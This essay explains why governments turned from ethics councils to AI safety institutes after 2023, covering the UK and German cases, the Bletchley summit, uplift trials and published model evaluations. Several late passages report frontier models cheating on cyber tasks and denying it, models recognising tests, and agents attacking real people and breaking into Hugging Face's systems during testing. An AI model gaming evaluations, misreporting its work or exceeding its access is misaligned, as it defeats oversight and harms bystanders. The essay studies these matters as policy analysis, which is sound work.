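# From ethics councils to AI safety institutes: why governments shifted after 2023

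## What did ethics councils do, and what did governments set up in 2023?

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about ten other governments followed. Before then, a government that wanted outside advice on the social effects of a new technology often went to an ethics council, a standing group of appointed experts that deliberates on moral and social questions and advises government, usually without power to test or regulate. The UK government closed the advisory board of its data ethics centre in September 2023. Within eight weeks, at the beginning of November, it turned a taskforce of AI researchers into a permanent institute.

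The institutes concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the threshold rises whenever a stronger model appears. The institutes mainly use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) says that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for putting a model on the market.

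### How an ethics council works

Germany has a long-established ethics council, though it deals mainly with the life sciences. The German Ethics Council began work on 11 April 2008 under an act of parliament, succeeding a National Ethics Council that the federal government had created in 2001. The president of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, appoints its members. There should be 26, none of whom may sit in the federal parliament or government, according to the German Ethics Council's *The Ethics Council*. They serve honorary four-year terms, renewable once, and have expertise in science, medicine, theology, philosophy, law and economics. Party politics still affects the council through nominations. In June 2024 the Bundestag rejected the candidate of the AfD, a far-right party, and the German Ethics Council (2024) announced that it would continue with 25 members.

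Ethics councils deliberate and produce written opinions. Under its founding act, the German Ethics Council may choose its own subjects or take them from parliament or the government. It sends each opinion to both before publication, holds at least one public event a year and reports annually on its work and the state of public debate. In its first ten years it produced 24 opinions, on subjects ranging from preimplantation genetic diagnosis to Big Data. It can only make recommendations, but because a statute established it, a minister who dislikes its opinions cannot simply let it lapse.

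### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The UK also meant to give its own council for data and AI legal protection. In its June 2018 consultation on a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government called a statutory footing "critical in building the Centre's long term capacity, independence and authority". More than 100 organisations and individuals replied. Most wanted an adviser rather than another regulator, but they disagreed about what its priorities should be. Businesses feared it would focus too much on ethics and too little on innovation, while charities and academics doubted that a body with close links to industry could challenge unethical practice.

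The UK government's reply, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), gave the centre three tasks: to look for gaps in regulation, to set out good practice and to advise on action. The centre would at first be an advisory committee of the culture and digital department, staffed by that department's civil servants, and its chair would have to agree its work programme with the secretary of state. The government promised to answer substantive recommendations within six months and to lay the centre's annual report before Parliament. It still intended to legislate after this first phase.

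The best-known early work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was a review of bias in algorithmic decisions about individuals in recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. *An overview of the CDEI's review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) reported clear evidence that algorithms can entrench old human biases or introduce new ones, but much less evidence on whether they are more biased than the human decisions they replace. Polling for the review suggested that people cared more about whether an outcome was fair than about whether an algorithm had helped produce it. The centre recommended that organisations collect data to look for bias in their own decisions, that the government explain how equality law applies to algorithms, and that the law require every public body to be open about using algorithms in significant decisions about individuals.

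That last recommendation led to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. Adoption was slow at first, and one board member complained in 2023 that central government had made little use of it. But by 2026 departments had to follow it, as panel chair Jeni Tennison notes in the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026).

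The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) never gained statutory independence. In September 2021 the minister John Whittingdale told the House of Commons that its status as an expert committee was "adequate" (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021, Lords version). The centre would no longer report to Parliament separately from its department, and its main job would be to put the government's own data and AI policy into practice. Whittingdale appointed a new advisory board at the same time. From then on the CDEI was a team of civil servants with a panel of outside experts, which was the only part that resembled an ethics council.

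### From April to September 2023

On 24 April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the UK institute. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce's purpose was to secure "sovereign" British capability and to spread safe and reliable models through the economy. The money was for infrastructure and public-service procurement, with pilots in public services due within six months. The taskforce was not set up as a safety body, and safety was included largely because adoption depended on public trust.

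Over the summer the government closed another advisory body, the AI Council, whose independent members had advised on AI policy since 2019. They last met on 21 June. The UK government's *AI Council* (2023) said that their terms were ending and that the department would draw on a wider group of expert advisers. The government used almost the same words about the CDEI board two months later.

That board met for the last time on 5 September. According to the minutes, published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), staff had taken on work because of the new emphasis on AI safety, including support for the international AI Safety Summit that the UK was to host in November. When board members remarked that "AI safety" was ambiguous, staff replied that for the taskforce and the summit, "safety" referred to "long-term frontier risks concerning AI". Members also worried that the "AI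 Summit and Taskforce surge" would take staff away from work on algorithmic transparency. When Whittingdale joined the meeting to thank them for their service, they told him that the summit's framing might divide the wider AI community and suggested that the government define "safety".

Two days later the taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and published its first progress report. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, wrote that its mission was to build a research team able to evaluate risk at the frontier of AI, and much of the report was about hiring. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) also named seven members of an advisory board of its own. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and three were national security officials, including the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The others were a senior general practitioner and Matt Clifford,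 the prime minister's representative for the summit. Nobody on the list was there as an ethicist, lawyer or social scientist, although the taskforce did bring in two people on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop "social evaluations".

The CDEI board closed on 9 September. Viscount Camrose, a minister in the department, told the Lords that members' fixed terms ended that month and that the centre would now consult a broader pool of experts (Camrose, 2023, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*). The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and the interim chair, had "strong suspicions" about the decision and said nobody had discussed it with him beforehand. Another member, speaking anonymously, had assumed the board would continue, but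 around August officials told members at short notice that it would not. This member also saw a loss of independence, because the board had come through the public appointments process and had published its minutes, while officials would simply pick names from the new pool.

The two accounts are more compatible than the headline suggests. The members' terms had run out. *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), a set of farewell statements from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, gives their dates of service as 2021 to 2023, so "sacked" is too strong. But the end of their terms doesn't explain why the government appointed no successors, and one member, the law professor Marion Oswald, wrote in her farewell of the board's "disbanding". The objections of 5 September can't have caused the closure, because members had heard of it weeks before. In *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the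 computer scientist Wendy Hall, who had lost her seat when the AI Council ended, told the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee that no independent board was left to advise the government on AI strategy as a whole. She wanted a council restored alongside the taskforce rather than a wider remit for the taskforce.

### The Bletchley summit and the two institutes

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. An early paragraph lists human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, ethics, bias mitigation and privacy among the matters that need attention, and calls them all "critically important". But the signatories left those matters to "existing fora and other relevant initiatives". Their own agenda focused on frontier risk, especially in cybersecurity, biotechnology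 and disinformation. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, including tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability". They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

Soon afterwards, Hall and the policy consultant Ben Hawes drew attention to this division in *After the Summit* (Hawes and Hall, 2023). They wrote that the text mentions concerns about fairness and rights but its resolutions do not cover them, and that for many people these concerns are "what's the matter with AI". They thought it reasonable to argue that the summit should have made these concerns central. But they saw no obvious sign that agreement on long-term risks had held back international work on the nearer ones, which was going on elsewhere.

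Both institutes were announced during the summit. On 1 November the US vice president, Kamala Harris, announced the American one in a speech in London. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, and would turn NIST's existing guidance on AI risk into practical evaluations and technical advice for other agencies. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasted this emphasis on carrying out policy with the British plan for research at the frontier. The UK government launched its institute a day later. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it promised to test new models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the unlikely extreme of humanity losing control of AI. The same afternoon, ten governments, the EU and ten companies discussed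 safety testing in a separate session. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants.

The founding paper gives the UK institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to do this through three functions: evaluating advanced systems, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The early evaluations were to cover four areas:

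- dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone commit cybercrime, acquire a weapon or run a disinformation campaign;
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation, psychological effects and damage to democracy;
- the safety and security of the system, above all how easily an attacker can defeat its safeguards;
- loss of control, for example a model's ability to deceive its operators or to copy itself without human help.

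The second area overlaps heavily with the CDEI's subject matter, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named the CDEI first among the organisations whose work the institute would build on. Its definition of AI safety was also far wider than the one the board had heard in September, covering physical, psychological, social and economic harms at any scale from one person to the whole world.

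The institute had little more formal authority than an ethics council. "The Institute is not a regulator", the department wrote, and it would neither certify a system as safe nor take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. It depended on developers to provide their models voluntarily. But it also had its own researchers, priority use of public supercomputers, promises of access from the leading companies, and a budget. The government committed to continuing the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year to the end of the decade, as long as the need could be shown.

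### Did other countries replace an ethics body?

"Shift" describes the UK well, although the government closed a board and kept the office that supported it. In February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a name chosen to reflect its mission more accurately, according to the UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. The minister Ian Murray later told Parliament that the remit had not changed with the name (Murray, 2025, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*). In January 2025 the department split up the unit. Algorithmic transparency and other public-sector work went to the Government Digital Service, work on checking commercial AI systems went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and public attitudes research went to a digital inclusion team (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2025, *Continuing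 to drive responsible adoption of technology*).

Something like the old board returned in 2026, when a Responsible AI Advisory Panel with an independent chair and 14 outside members first met on 2 March. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists Neil Lawrence as a member. The panel covers the public sector's own use of AI. Tennison calls it a pilot and "not a governance body", and says it cannot give assurance that public bodies are acting responsibly. In July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, while the Government Digital Service, which hosts the panel, moved to the culture department.

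Germany kept its Ethics Council and added a safety institute. The National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI Safety and Security Institute, modelled on the British one, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, also describe the decision as a shift, towards more capacity inside government to understand advanced AI. By 1 September the institute had opened in Berlin under the digital and interior ministries (Invest in Berlin, *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute*, 2026). Two days later, Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, pointed out that the government had yet to settle many of the questions on which the institute's usefulness depends. The Ethics Council keeps its statute,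 and the members who took office in 2024 have terms running to 2028.

France also set up an institute alongside an ethics body. A pilot committee on digital ethics had worked with the national bioethics committee since 2019, and the government made the pilot committee permanent by decree in May 2024. In January 2025, France announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security. The German industry association Bitkom (2026) listed France, the UK and the US among the countries that already had an institute when Germany founded its own.

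Singapore is harder to classify because the evidence that its AI safety institute replaced its ethics council is thin. It announced an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data in 2018, the year the CDEI was founded. At Bletchley it agreed to develop evaluation tools with the UK, and in 2024 it designated a university research centre as its AI safety institute. Its minister did not mention the council in his statement at the British launch, and it is unclear how active the council is in 2026.

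The United States had no national AI ethics council to close when it set up its AI safety institute. Its last presidential bioethics commission had ended in January 2017. The nearest equivalent in 2023 was the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress had provided for in a 2020 law. It advised on competitiveness, the workforce and ethical questions. The committee kept working after NIST set up the institute, which still exists in late 2026 under its third name.

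## Why did governments want staff who could test AI models?

In August 2021, two years before the UK closed its data ethics board, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments start measuring AI themselves. Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Clark had co-founded the AI company Anthropic and sat on the CDEI's advisory board. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that new technology, from facial recognition to deepfakes, kept catching governments off guard because officials lacked detailed and timely information. They wanted governments to track AI as they already track inflation or road traffic.

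By 2023 the case had grown. Drawn together from several documents, it runs like this:

- AI capabilities change faster than a committee can report on them.
- Nobody outside a company can check the company's tests of its own models.
- Some tests need classified knowledge.
- Policy should rest on measured facts.
- So the state needs its own researchers, computing power and access to models.

### Do the premises hold?

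Whittlestone and Clark thought that governments' habit of convening experts was "too ad-hoc and slow". They accepted that an ad hoc group is sometimes the best source, for instance when very little is known, but a government that isn't monitoring AI continuously may not notice that it needs one. The CDEI, for example, published its review of bias in algorithms in 2020, two years after the government had settled the centre's tasks. But technical bodies can be slow too. The US institute took three years to publish its draft guidance on measuring uplift. And some questions don't change with each new model, such as what a public body owes someone when an algorithm has helped to decide their case. The speed of AI is therefore a good reason to monitor capabilities continuously, but a weak reason to give up slower deliberation.

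The worry about companies testing themselves is better founded. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce warned that without a "neutral third party" AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Earlier, in May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) had made a more technical version of the argument. Thirteen of its 21 authors then worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The paper called for evaluations of whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and whether it tends to use them harmfully.

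Shevlane and colleagues thought a developer's own tests were essential, because its staff know the model's design and have deeper access than outsiders usually get. But a developer can train a model to pass its tests. This may happen by accident, when test questions leak into the training data, or on purpose, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Either way, a good score no longer shows that the model is safe, so the paper suggested that auditors keep some tests private. These are reasons to have an outside tester, though not necessarily a public one. The paper asked policymakers to require external audits and to invest in organisations that could carry them out, but it did not call for a state laboratory.

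The best reason for putting testers inside government is that some tests require classified knowledge. Whittlestone and Clark noted that some monitoring would depend on secret data that only governments hold. A tester cannot judge a model's advice on building a weapon without knowing what good advice would look like. Publishing test questions or results may also be dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues warned that results can reveal that a new kind of attack is possible, and that someone could train a harmful model on the questions. The taskforce cited national security as its reason for setting up an advisory board that included security officials. However, these reasons apply far more to biological, chemical and cyber risks than to bias or manipulation, and even for the first three the taskforce relied on private partners, including the security firm Trail of Bits and the research organisation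 RAND.

When governments base policy on measurements, it matters who chooses what to measure. Whittlestone and Clark's main example was bias. In 2019 NIST had tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many performed unequally across demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously. The emphasis had moved by November 2023, when the Bletchley summit opened with demonstrations by the taskforce. The AI Safety Institute, as the UK institute was then called, said in its third progress report that these were partly intended "to ground the discussion in the evidence". A demonstration gives evidence that a model can do something, but it is also a way to persuade ministers that this capability is the one to worry about.

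The early advocates knew that measurement has limits. Whittlestone and Clark wrote that datasets and metrics would not be enough to assess AI's effects on society, and they feared that a government might build a measurement body unconnected to actual decisions. Shevlane and colleagues left out risks that depend mainly on social, political and economic forces, since testing a model reveals little about them. They also warned that a model might behave well only because it detected that it was being tested, and that people might trust a good result too much. These problems remain, and *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments must track capabilities if they are to restrain AI in time, concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

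### From one researcher to a team

The early papers support the three parts of the argument's conclusion unevenly. Whittlestone and Clark made a good case for public researchers, who could fit their work to the decisions ministers face, advise other departments and make the state less dependent on contractors. But in a footnote they rejected privileged access to companies' internal information. They expected governments to test what any customer could buy.

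The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, aimed to give government researchers the same resources they would have at a leading AI company. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised "deep model access", and the prime minister's data science team was helping to provide computing power. Such access lets a government examine a model before its public release, which the 2021 proposal would not have made possible.

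Hogarth's strongest evidence was that when he arrived in June 2023, the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had over 50 years of combined experience, and on 30 October Hogarth (2023) reported that the total had reached 150 years. By the fourth progress report, in spring 2024, the AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

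These numbers show how little expertise the department had to start with. They are a weaker measure of what it gained, because a team can have years of experience and still lack good tests. But with a single specialist, the department could hardly have judged a company's safety claims even if the company had handed over all its data, which is a reason for government to have some expert staff whoever runs the tests.

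### Does the tester have to be a government body?

In October 2026 a private organisation gained the kind of access that Whittlestone and Clark had not wanted even governments to have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that grew out of ARC Evals, one of the taskforce's first partners. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic provides desks, equipment and access to internal tools, but it can require the evaluators to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

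Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. An evaluator can look at the private material and tell the public what it implies. On 5 November, METR published a first test of this idea, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

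METR was free to share its main conclusions, but not all of its evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked the company to explain. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the redacted information could accelerate other developers and that the committee could not have it. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public no longer has to rely on Anthropic's own account of its rate of progress, but it has to trust METR's assessment without seeing most of the key evidence.

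Whether METR's assessments can be relied on depends partly on its independence. In September, after Anthropic had promised the access but before it began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and works out of a research centre that also hosts employees of AI companies. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. Above all, Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

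The evaluators did tell readers how much the company had removed, which suggests that friendship hasn't stopped them from speaking up. The point about authority is harder to answer, but it applies to public testers too. The UK institute relies on voluntary access, and the committee that Anthropic turned down belongs to a national parliament. A public body can't make a company open its files unless a law gives it that power. *The Closing Window* proposes laws that would make it mandatory to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and would protect whistleblowers.

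A public body has a clearer advantage in how it is funded. Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Ministers also answer to Parliament for a public body's work, whereas nobody does so for METR's.

A tester needs skill, independence and access, and a non-profit can have all three to some degree. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said tests must also be repeatable, EconoTimes reported. The state is hard to replace when tests use secret information, a company won't cooperate, or someone must decide what to do about the result.

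### What an uplift evaluation can settle

Uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, illustrates what testing can settle and what is left to judgement. Evaluators can measure it with a randomised trial. In an example with invented figures, 400 novices attempt a safe stand-in for one step in making a weapon, and half of them, chosen at random, may use the model. Without the model, 20 of 200 succeed (10%), and with it, 50 of 200 succeed (25%), so the uplift is 15 percentage points.

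Another 400 people would give a slightly different answer, so the result needs a margin of error. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 points. Going about two standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 22 points. The trial is good evidence that the model helps, though not of exactly how much. With only 40 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −1 to 31 points, and the evaluators could not rule out that the model made no difference.

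The measured uplift depends on the trial's design. It will probably shrink if the group without the model can use a search engine, and grow if the group with the model has had weeks to learn to use it well. Safeguards that block dangerous requests will also lower it, unless participants find a way round them. The results are hard to interpret if researchers don't report these choices.

The US institute is still working out how to run such studies. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invited comments on a first public draft of its guidance on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST now uses for advanced AI.) In a document on open questions in AI measurement, NIST observed that some benchmark results lack error bars and that many evaluations lack a relevant baseline, such as how well people do unaided.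 Either omission would spoil the invented trial; for example, readers could not interpret the 25% without the 10% baseline.

Even a perfect trial would not show how dangerous the model is. If a weapon takes five steps of this kind, each with the same odds and independent of the others, a novice's chance of completing them all rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Two officials could truthfully describe this result in different ways, one as a hundredfold increase and the other as a novice who will almost certainly fail. The danger also depends on how many people would try and how much harm a success would do, and the trial measured neither.

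Even a good estimate of all these things would not settle whether the risk is acceptable. The same model might help thousands of medical researchers, while the people exposed to the risk might never use it. Someone has to weigh the benefits to one group against the risk to the other, and someone has to decide whether the company, a minister, a legislature or the public should make that judgement. Governments used to send questions of this kind to ethics councils.

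### Other explanations for the shift

The case for testing capacity was good, but that does not prove it persuaded ministers. Whittlestone and Clark's paper had been public for 15 months when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the UK's technology department did not hire its lone frontier researcher until April 2023, the month the government announced the taskforce. The timing is strong evidence that ChatGPT made ministers pay attention, but it does not explain why they turned to testing, because the taskforce did not start out as a safety body. In September, ministers were still telling the UK Parliament that the £100 million was to help the country adopt safe AI, although they said in the same statement that the taskforce's new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk.

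The UK's wish to lead internationally explains more about the summer of 2023. The government modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Covid vaccines, with similar delegated authority and a chair who reported directly to the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth's first report mentions the coming summit repeatedly and says that the taskforce's evaluations "will help set a standard for the world". Having its own testing team would give the UK work to present at the summit, which helps to explain the haste. But ambition alone would not have led ministers to choose tests, because a country can seek leadership in many ways, including through regulation.

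Another explanation is that governments were influenced by their advisers. In September 2023 Politico reported that people linked to effective altruism had helped to shift the attention of Rishi Sunak's government towards the most extreme risks. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members put preventing human extinction first. Several people who co-wrote the 2023 evaluation paper also took roles in the new British body. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board, Divya Siddarth came on secondment, and Jade Leung became the institute's chief technology officer. Whittlestone and Clark had thanked Matt Clifford, later vice-chair of the taskforce's board, for comments in 2021.

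One reply to Politico's account is that the worry had spread far beyond one movement. Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. Few people knew how to test frontier models in 2023, so almost any government that wanted to would have hired from the same small group. Siddarth came to work on social evaluations, and the security officials on the board had their own reasons to care about weapons and cyberattacks. The overlap shows how the idea of testing for extreme risks reached the government, and probably why those risks came first. It is not evidence that advisers imposed a policy ministers would otherwise have rejected.

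Finally, ministers had lost interest in the CDEI. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, they gave up the plan to make it independent, and departments were slow to adopt its transparency standard. This suggests that the centre had little influence well before frontier AI became a priority. It also helps explain the decision not to replace the board in 2023, but not why the new body was a laboratory. The government could have given the CDEI its own testers, and the bias audits that Clark had proposed would have suited it well.

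Germany offers a rough check on these explanations. When it decided to found its institute, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, it had no summit of its own to prepare for and its Ethics Council was secure in law. The circumstances that pushed the UK in 2023 were mostly absent, but the German government still wanted people who could test models. It may have been copying the British institute, which it evidently considered worth copying.

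## What have the institutes and their international network achieved?

Seven AI safety institutes existed within a year of the Bletchley summit, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). The paper groups those of the UK, the US and Japan together as technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. Evaluations were central to their research, standards work and cooperation with other countries. At that point, only the UK had published much about specific tests. The US had detailed plans, while Japan intended to use tests developed elsewhere.

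Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in this design, because a small team of experts with no rules to enforce could move quickly and stay out of political fights. But they described three risks. The institutes might specialise so narrowly that they neglected fairness or economic competitiveness. They might duplicate the work of standards bodies or of each other. And they had to work so closely with AI companies that they might lose their impartiality.

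The table combines figures that Araujo and colleagues collected in 2024 with newer ones for the UK and the US from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was the US institute's name from June 2025 to October 2026.) Australia is missing because it set up its institute after the 2024 study.

| Body | Funding and staff | Role and powers |
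|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Almost six times the US institute's funding and more than three times its staff (2026) | Tests models and does research; no regulatory powers |
| US institute | About $15 million (2026); around a dozen staff (2024) | Tests models and helps to develop voluntary standards; no regulatory powers |
| Japan | Unclear (2024) | Studies test methods and drafts standards; no regulatory powers |
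| Canada | C$50 million (2024) | Evaluations; few details public in 2024 |
| Singapore | $37 million to set up its research centre (2022) | Research |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up (2024) | Regulates AI across the EU and evaluates models |

The American figure includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Without the loan, the institute has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Both comparisons put the British budget at roughly $80–90 million a year. The US, which has most of the leading AI companies, therefore spends far less on public testing than the UK. Testing is also getting more expensive. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reported that the pace of development and rapidly rising computing costs were straining evaluators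 as models became harder to measure.

### Testing by consent

Developers can refuse to take part in testing, except in the EU. In April 2024, months after the leading companies had promised access, the press reported that some were withholding models from testers. Access has improved since. By May 2026, the US institute had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. The UK institute had evaluated over 30 models by December 2025, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Araujo and colleagues thought that being part of government had probably helped the institutes negotiate, because governments may later legislate if companies refuse a request.

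It is hard to tell what the testing changed, because most of the results are private. UK AISI acknowledged that it had previously shared them mainly within government and with AI companies. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the US institute's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found but none that the US institute found. Developers can fix weaknesses they know about, so this is good evidence that the British tests are useful to companies, though it doesn't show that a test has ever stopped a release.

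### Three published evaluations

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had made it available on 16 July and planned to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. The institutes published their results on 23 July, in time to warn people who defend computer networks. CAISI (2026) describes two tests.

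The first was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run code of its choice on the target. The strongest models achieved it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

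In the other test, the institutes had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the most capable US models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models completed it in six and seven.

One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the test is better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind the best model than of how far behind it was. The network also had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

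Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. The institutes could publish that finding, but they couldn't make Moonshot act on it. The visible response came from the US Congress, where Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the finding in a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August and asked how the department would respond (Khanna, 2026).

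The US institute had tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a few weeks earlier. Because Z.ai had released the weights, the institute could download the model and run it on its own servers without asking for access. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) checked that claim with PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The gap was smaller on a public coding test, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. One possible reason is that questions from the public test had leaked into the training data.

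The institute judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It also found a gap in GLM-5.2's safeguards, because the model refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. The evaluation corrected a developer's claim and was the kind of independent check that advocates of public testing had wanted. However, the model was already public, and anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

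Scores also depend on how evaluators set up a test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the American report and 24% in the joint one two weeks later. Researchers at the UK institute have found that the amount of computing power they allow an AI agent changes its measured capability. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools.)

In the third evaluation, in July 2026, the UK institute tested whether five frontier models cheated on cyber tasks. All five did, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Cheating could affect every other result, because a model that gets round a task may earn a score that is a poor measure of its ability. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI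 systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening.

A month later the institute disclosed a failure of its own. It had given agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Companies have had similar accidents. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, Axios reported. The UK institute deserves credit for disclosing its failure,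 but the incident shows that testing dangerous capabilities can itself put people at risk.

### The international network

In May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They wanted their technical work to be compatible, so that one institute could use another's results. China was not part of the network. Araujo and colleagues noted that China preferred to cooperate through the United Nations, and that only high-income countries had set up institutes so far.

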